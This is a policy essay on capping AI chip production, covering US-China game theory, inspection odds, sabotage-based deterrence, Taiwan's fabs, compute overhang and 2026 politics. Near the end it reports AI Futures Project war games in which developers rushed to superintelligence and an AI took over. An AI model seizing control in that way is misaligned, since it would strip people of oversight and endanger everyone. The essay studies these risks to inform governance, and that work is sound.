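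Alexander replies that AI conversations are not private now. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, it emerged that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to report the attacker's earlier messages to the police. The American government can order companies to hand over stored conversations. But a company can contest such an order in court, and a government with its own tap on the conversations would not need the company to hand them over. Counting chips at factories does not require mass surveillance, but checking what every data centre does could make such surveillance much easier.

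### Safeguards against abuse

Several governments could allocate chips jointly. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee, CoCom, to decide which technologies companies could sell to communist countries, and any member could block an exception to the restrictions. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a closer precedent because it restricts production. It gave developing countries about ten extra years to comply and set up a fund to help them. But sharing chips would be harder, because governments want more of them, while the protocol's members all planned to stop using the chemicals.

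Published rules leave officials less room for favouritism. American regulators once awarded radio frequencies by comparing applicants at hearings, and later by lottery. Since 1994 they have mostly used auctions. Auctions favour the rich, so until 2003 regulators also limited how much spectrum a mobile phone company could hold in one area. Governments could allocate chips the same way, by auction with a limit on each owner's share of compute. They could also reserve some chips for public use. CNAS wants Congress to spend more on a national programme that gives researchers access to compute.

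Courts could hear appeals from companies and countries that were refused chips, but they would have to rule quickly. If two developers started with the same amount of compute, and one's stood still while the other's grew 2.5-fold a year, the first would have 16% as much as its rival after a two-year case. American export-control decisions are largely exempt from ordinary judicial review, so Congress would have to change the law. For disputes between countries, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* contrasts Plan A, which leaves them to bargaining, with the World Trade Organization's formal procedures. But those procedures depend on the strongest members cooperating. The organisation's appeals body has not worked since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

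Expiry dates would force legislators to vote again before chip controls could continue, but only if the law also ruled out extending the controls under emergency powers. When the main American law on export controls lapsed in 2001, presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls going until Congress passed a new law in 2018.

Monitoring only the largest clusters would do the most to limit surveillance. If all 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in clusters of 16, MIRI's threshold, officials would have to track 1.25 million clusters. With a threshold of 10,000, there could be at most 2,000. Large American banks similarly face stricter rules than small ones, but political pressure can move such thresholds. Congress raised the main banking threshold from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion in 2018, and Silicon Valley Bank, which was below the new level, failed in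 2023. AI companies would also want a higher threshold, while better algorithms would make smaller clusters more dangerous, creating pressure to lower it.

All these safeguards could fail if the government that allocates chips also controls a military that relies on AI. Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Those rules would help even if one company had most of the chips.

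## Could production controls provoke a race, a war or a sudden jump in AI?

Production controls could start a race if governments suspect each other of cheating, or a war if governments enforce them with attacks or use them to keep a rival weak. They are less likely than limits on training to cause a sudden jump in AI, because they leave fewer chips available to suddenly put to use. These risks depend heavily on whether the United States and China both want the limits, and in late 2026 the American president does not.

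### Why each country fears stopping alone

Suppose the United States and China each choose between limiting AI and racing to build the most capable systems. The table lists illustrative scores for each outcome, with the American score first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China both prefer mutual restraint, worth 3 points to each, to a mutual race, worth 1. But each scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does. Without a way to hold each other to an agreement, both race, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma.

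When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause if AI became too dangerous, he said he did not know, because China might carry on. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes the interview.

People disagree most about the score for racing alone. A Lawfare article opposing the race accepts that the winner might gain unassailable military dominance and that the loser might face annihilation in a war. The political scientist James Fearon, however, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that advanced AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, so the loser could still deter an attack.

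Leaders who expected an uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone would give racing alone a much lower score. If that score were 2 instead of 4, neither country would want to race against a rival it knew was holding back. Both might still race if each wrongly expected the other to, but convincing their leaders of the danger would partly replace inspection.

### What inspection changes

Now suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, early enough for the other country to start racing too. A country that they catch scores 1 and a country that escapes scores 4, so cheating is worth 4 − 3*p* on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 3. Cheating therefore stops paying once *p* is above one-third. More generally, inspection deters cheating if

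*p* > (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*),

where *T* is the score for racing alone, *R* for mutual restraint and *P* for a mutual race. If leaders think racing alone is worth 10, inspectors must catch 78% of cheats.

Inspectors can miss most violations and still catch most secret projects. If a project needs five illegal shipments of chips and inspectors have a 30% chance of noticing each, they have an 83% chance of noticing at least one. This assumes the chances are independent, which would be wrong if the project had found a reliable way to fool inspectors.

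AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says governments could start without new technology by sending people to check by hand that each other's chips are switched off. Owners would lose the income from those chips while engineers built data centres that inspectors could monitor, which might take 6 to 18 months.

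Inspection also helps if it leaves a cheater with too few chips to gain much. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that a project with the 1.5% of chips that officials fail to find would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks such a small project could produce superintelligence in two years should expect today's leading companies to do it within months. This comparison is a good argument for an agreement, but it does not make inspection more reliable.

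Chip smuggling makes it harder for a country to prove that its promises are honest. Kokotajlo worries that China might want an agreement but be unable to account for smuggled chips, and that the United States would assume a secret project was using them. Kokotajlo therefore wants the United States to either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

Mistaken accusations are also a danger. If inspectors had a 2% chance each year of wrongly convincing one country that the other was cheating, an agreement would have an 18% chance of ending that way within ten years. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, thinks the long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence arrives makes such miscalculations more likely, and that faster development might therefore be more stable. A cap on chips would lengthen that period. Inspectors could reduce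 uncertainty about a rival's actions, but not about what the technology would soon be able to do.

### Countries that stay outside

MIRI argues that an agreement can succeed without every country if its members control most chips, fabs and cloud services. Without new chips, countries outside the agreement would lose computing power as their existing ones wore out. Members would also forbid their citizens to help with prohibited research anywhere, so a researcher who moved abroad to do it could face arrest. Countries that joined would get access to the members' computing power for approved uses, and poorer ones would get help with the cost of monitoring.

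The United States and China have received about 82% of the world's AI compute since 2022. If other countries held the remaining 18% at the end of 2025, they had about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. If those chips lost a fifth of their capacity each year and nobody replaced them, these countries would still have about 1.2 million after five years, close to the average that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each held at the end of 2025. No single country besides the United States and China has that many, but several together might. MIRI accepts that every country with a very large number of chips has to join.

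Countries outside the agreement could also weaken it without building superintelligence. Their companies would avoid the cost of safety rules, so they could undercut member countries' companies, which would then lobby their governments to leave. MIRI suggests that members ban imports of AI services from non-members to prevent this. Outsiders might also develop algorithms good enough to cancel the members' advantage in chips, though MIRI thinks this would take a country with little compute many years.

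MIRI also concedes that under a partial agreement cautious countries would slow down while reckless ones continued. If the chip controls failed, the agreement could put the people least worried about safety in the lead. A small coalition might therefore be worse than none, and the case for going ahead without everyone is convincing only if the members control the chip supply.

### Enforcing a limit by force

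MIRI would have members respond to a country that kept moving towards superintelligence first with sanctions, then with cyberattacks, and then by seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases, members could destroy the hardware. They would try to limit harm to bystanders, but the target might well treat any step beyond sanctions as an act of war.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries respond to a state that pursues dangerous technology, but neither example is encouraging. North Korea has nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Sabotage did not settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The threat of force is also least believable against a country that has nuclear weapons.

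Production controls could hasten the development of superintelligence, which they are meant to prevent. MIRI points out that a government might rush to build a superintelligence if it believed it could finish before anyone stopped it. Other governments might then leave the agreement and race too, because they were unsure that sabotage would stop the first government.

Some strategists think governments could rely on sabotage without a treaty. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each country would hold back because it expected rivals to attack any project close to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that countries cannot easily see how close their rivals are. Records of chip production would help by showing who has the hardware for a large project, but they would not reveal a breakthrough in algorithms.

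The sabotage could also come from a country that isn't worried about safety. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects, because Russia cannot otherwise compete.

### Taiwan's fabs

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI processors, and China claims the island. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) points out that moving the industry would take years.

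Taiwan's chip fabs may help to keep the peace. Both China and the United States rely on their chips, and an invasion would probably ruin the fabs, which cannot run for long without foreign parts, software and engineers. Some Taiwanese politicians call this their "silicon shield". Export controls weaken this protection, because a country that cannot buy the best chips loses less if the fabs stop.

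The fabs could also become a target. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were a year or two away from superintelligence, they might blockade Taiwan or destroy its fabs to stop those companies.

If controls cut off new chips to the United States but not to China, China would not catch up quickly. At the end of 2025, the United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents and China had about 2 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei to add less than 0.9 million in 2026. At that rate, China would need about 14 years to match the American stock, though the real figure would be lower because Huawei's output is growing. But an American company close to superintelligence could build it with chips it already had.

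A production cap that the United States and China agreed on might make war less likely. If China received a guaranteed share of Taiwan's output, it would again have something to lose from an attack, and neither country could use the fabs to pull far ahead in AI. But a cap that the United States imposed alone would look to China much like the existing export controls.

A war over Taiwan could also end an agreement, even if the agreement did not cause the war. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the two governments might stop sharing information about their AI projects, fear that the other was racing, and start racing themselves. Since the war would probably halt most new chip production, they would race mainly with the chips already installed. An agreement that had let the number of installed chips grow would then be more dangerous than one that had limited it.

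Building more fabs outside Taiwan would make the chip supply less vulnerable to a war over the island. It would also give the United States one less reason to prevent that war.

### Letting each side destroy the other's compute

The AI Futures Project wants to make a breakdown of the deal less dangerous by giving the United States and China the ability to destroy each other's new data centres. In one version, each country's chips need a regular code from the other country to keep running. In another, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each can seize the other's if the deal collapses. Kokotajlo prefers this to data centres at home because missiles aimed at sites near Washington could start a world war. If Canada or Mongolia refused, he expects that other countries would host them in return for money and influence.

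Forethought doubts that the threat of attack would work. By 2033, a country that broke the deal might reach superintelligence in two weeks. If its rivals took several days to notice and agree on a response, they could be too late. The country could also copy its models and methods to another site before its rivals attacked.

Carrying out the threat would also harm the country that made it. A nuclear power refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation, but under Plan A the country that has kept the deal must attack, and it then loses its own data centres in return. Forethought adds that it would have to destroy fabs and robots too, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. Otherwise, the country that cheated could quickly rebuild.

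Suppose a government rates the harm from losing its own data centres at 20 and the harm from a catastrophe caused by a rival's AI at 100. Even if an attack were certain to prevent the catastrophe, the government should attack only if it thought the catastrophe more than 20% likely. If the economy came to depend on AI so heavily that the harm from losing the data centres rose to 60, the threshold would rise to 60%. The threat to attack therefore becomes less believable as AI becomes more useful.

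Kokotajlo replies that this drawback is deliberate, because nobody should destroy compute over a tariff, and that governments could use ordinary diplomatic pressure against smaller dangers. Kokotajlo accepts that the United States might one day wrongly announce that it could build superintelligence safely, and go ahead because other countries were not frightened enough to attack. Kokotajlo still thinks this would be better than the present race, because researchers would have had several more years to work on safety.

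Another objection, from Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that easily destroyed data centres tempt a government to strike first in a crisis or after a false alarm. Forethought considers having highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres automatically after a violation. This would make the threat of attack more believable, but a false alarm would be even more dangerous because no person could stop the attack.

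Forethought also worries about who would be stronger if the deal failed and nobody carried out the threat. In Plan A, the US share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. China would also have all the published algorithms. The United States would still have more compute, but a new race would be much closer than the current one.

### Compute overhang

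Suppose governments limit the size of training runs for three years but let factories keep making chips. If the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be about 15.6 times as large (2.5³) when the limit ends. Developers could then start much larger training runs as soon as they gained control of enough chips. Researchers call this unused capacity a compute overhang.

Better algorithms can accumulate in the same way. If methods improve threefold a year and developers are not allowed to use them to train more capable models, three years of research would make each chip 27 times as effective once the limit ended.

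| What governments limit for three years | Increase in hardware | Unused gain from algorithms | Combined jump when the limits end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 15.6 times | 27 times | about 420 times |
| Training and chip production | none | 27 times | 27 times |
| Training, chip production and research on algorithms | none | none | none |

The table assumes that the limits on production and research stop all growth. Its estimate of the gain from algorithms is probably too high, because researchers would struggle to discover and test methods for large models they could not train.

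If governments limit chip production but not AI training, developers can use each new method as they find it. AI then keeps improving with the existing chips, but unused methods don't build up and cause a sudden jump later.

Chip supply could not rise immediately when production resumed, because making and packaging chips takes months. AI companies might still add chips faster than usual for a while by using advanced wafers that now go into phones, especially if memory makers had stockpiled HBM.

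The size of an overhang matters because more compute would speed up an intelligence explosion. Forethought assumes that ten times as much compute makes the explosion about five times faster, close to the AI Futures Project's best guess of six. On Forethought's assumption, 15.6 times as much compute would shorten a year-long explosion to under eight weeks.

Plan A would allow much more growth than this. In the scenario, the world's compute increases about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By Forethought's calculation, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These last figures extrapolate very far from a rough estimate, and some experiments take a fixed amount of time however many chips are available. But Forethought's point that a failed deal could be worse than no deal would hold even if the effect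 were only a fraction of this size.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the AI Futures Project has seen something similar in its role-playing exercises. The project has run about 100, and roughly ten began with the United States and China wanting a deal like Plan A. Those games went better on average than the rest. But in about two games, the players restricted compute without finding out what companies were doing with it. They made little progress on safety, partly because few people could work with advanced AI. A new government then lifted the limits, developers rushed to superintelligence, and AI took over. This is weak evidence, because in these games a player decides whether the AI is trustworthy.

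### Lifting a limit gradually

Governments can avoid a jump by lifting a limit in steps. Suppose the stock of chips is 15.6 times what developers may use and grows 2.5-fold a year. If governments raise the limit fivefold each year, that ratio halves every year, and developers can use the whole stock after about four years. Plan A works somewhat like this, with the two governments raising a ceiling on AI capabilities together.

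This works only if governments still control the limit when it ends. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026, after a suspension in 2023, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. The decades-long halt that MIRI wants would therefore need a much stronger agreement or a much smaller overhang.

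Capping production is the more cautious choice if collapse is likely, because it leaves fewer chips for a new race. But Kokotajlo wants compute to grow, partly because safer kinds of AI may need more of it. If a safe design took ten times as much computing, growth of 2.5-fold a year would provide enough in two and a half years. Under a cap, the developer would have to work much more slowly or give up the safer design. Kokotajlo also points out that people can destroy a data centre but cannot uninvent an algorithm. Even so, Kokotajlo calls a version of Plan A that bans new data centres and lets algorithms improve "a very reasonable alternative".

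### Starting with limits at home

The United States could limit its own companies before making a deal with anyone. Kokotajlo now wishes Plan A had begun this way. China would take an American proposal more seriously if the United States had already given something up. Without those limits, a dangerous breakthrough might also come while the two countries were still negotiating.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the government could do this with little preparation. It might begin with a short pause in which companies used all their compute to serve customers. Later it could reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that companies would have to publish. Another rule would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

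They prefer a version that would limit risk directly, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed just under that limit every month would still run a risk of about 11% over a year, which seems far too high for a safety rule to allow. They describe all these proposals as tentative.

These rules limit how companies use chips, not how many chips factories make. A cap on new chips that applied only to American companies would be harder to defend, because Huawei could keep expanding. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China. If the American stock stopped growing while China's doubled every year, China would catch up in just under three years.

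Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and may steal American methods. This is their reply to the usual objection to any American slowdown, that it would let China take the lead. Kokotajlo guesses that making companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers would slow American progress by 25 to 50%, and that China would catch up only a little.

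Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. If American progress fell to half its present speed and Chinese progress did not slow, China would catch up in 14 months. If Chinese progress slowed by a quarter because China had less to copy, catching up would take 28 months. The United States would have time to seek an agreement, but it could not slow down alone for many years and keep its lead.

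A longer lead would allow more time. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling and the copying of American models. But tougher chip controls could make China less willing to negotiate. Kokotajlo thinks the existing controls have probably made cooperation less likely, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes them as part of a race that nobody wins.

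Milder rules would set a country back much less than a slowdown would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would cost the United States perhaps 1 to 2%, while its advantage in compute is tenfold. That is a good answer to people who oppose all regulation because of China, but it does not apply to a pause or a tight cap on chips.

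### The politics of slowing AI in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further and called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

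President Trump rejected it within two days. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that he told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins." He accepted that some guardrails might be possible but blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. According to the Center for American Progress, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that the United States could not pause because China would not. The Center wanted the two countries to discuss slowing down at their September summit.

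Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington later that month and then ruled out cooperation on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). In terms of the payoff table, Trump sees a large prize for winning and little danger in the race. Better inspection would not change the mind of someone with that view.

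China did not welcome Amodei's proposal either. His essay also asked the United States to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines, and slower AI combined with a permanent American lead offers China very little. China's commerce ministry attacked the proposal as a Cold War script, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The same weekend, Xi promoted a Chinese-led network for open-source AI to developing countries, according to Hsiao (2026) in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*.

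China does accept some limits on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers China's AI regulations, which require models to be registered and tested, the most extensive and detailed in the world, and finds that they have not dramatically slowed innovation. Chinese officials can evidently control AI companies when they want to, but they have shown less sign of wanting to limit the country's total computing power.

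Amodei has since become more specific. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helped build the next one. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei said in December that a full pause would be acceptable only as part of a freeze that included China and that governments could verify. Hsiao notes that Amodei had conceded in September that such a limit might be impossible to achieve.

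Talks between the US and China may have more modest aims. In Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants some limits on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. The analyst Paul Triolo expects no arms control but hopes for a way to manage crises. Such an arrangement could make a mistaken accusation less dangerous even if neither country agreed to make fewer chips.

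In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, written before November's congressional elections, Garekar (2026) wrote that major American legislation also looked unlikely to pass before a serious accident.

In November, Andy Burnham proposed a different approach, an agreement on human control of AI that the British government calls the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, and Britain plans to pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would not limit the number of chips, so a government could sign it without giving up its place in the race.
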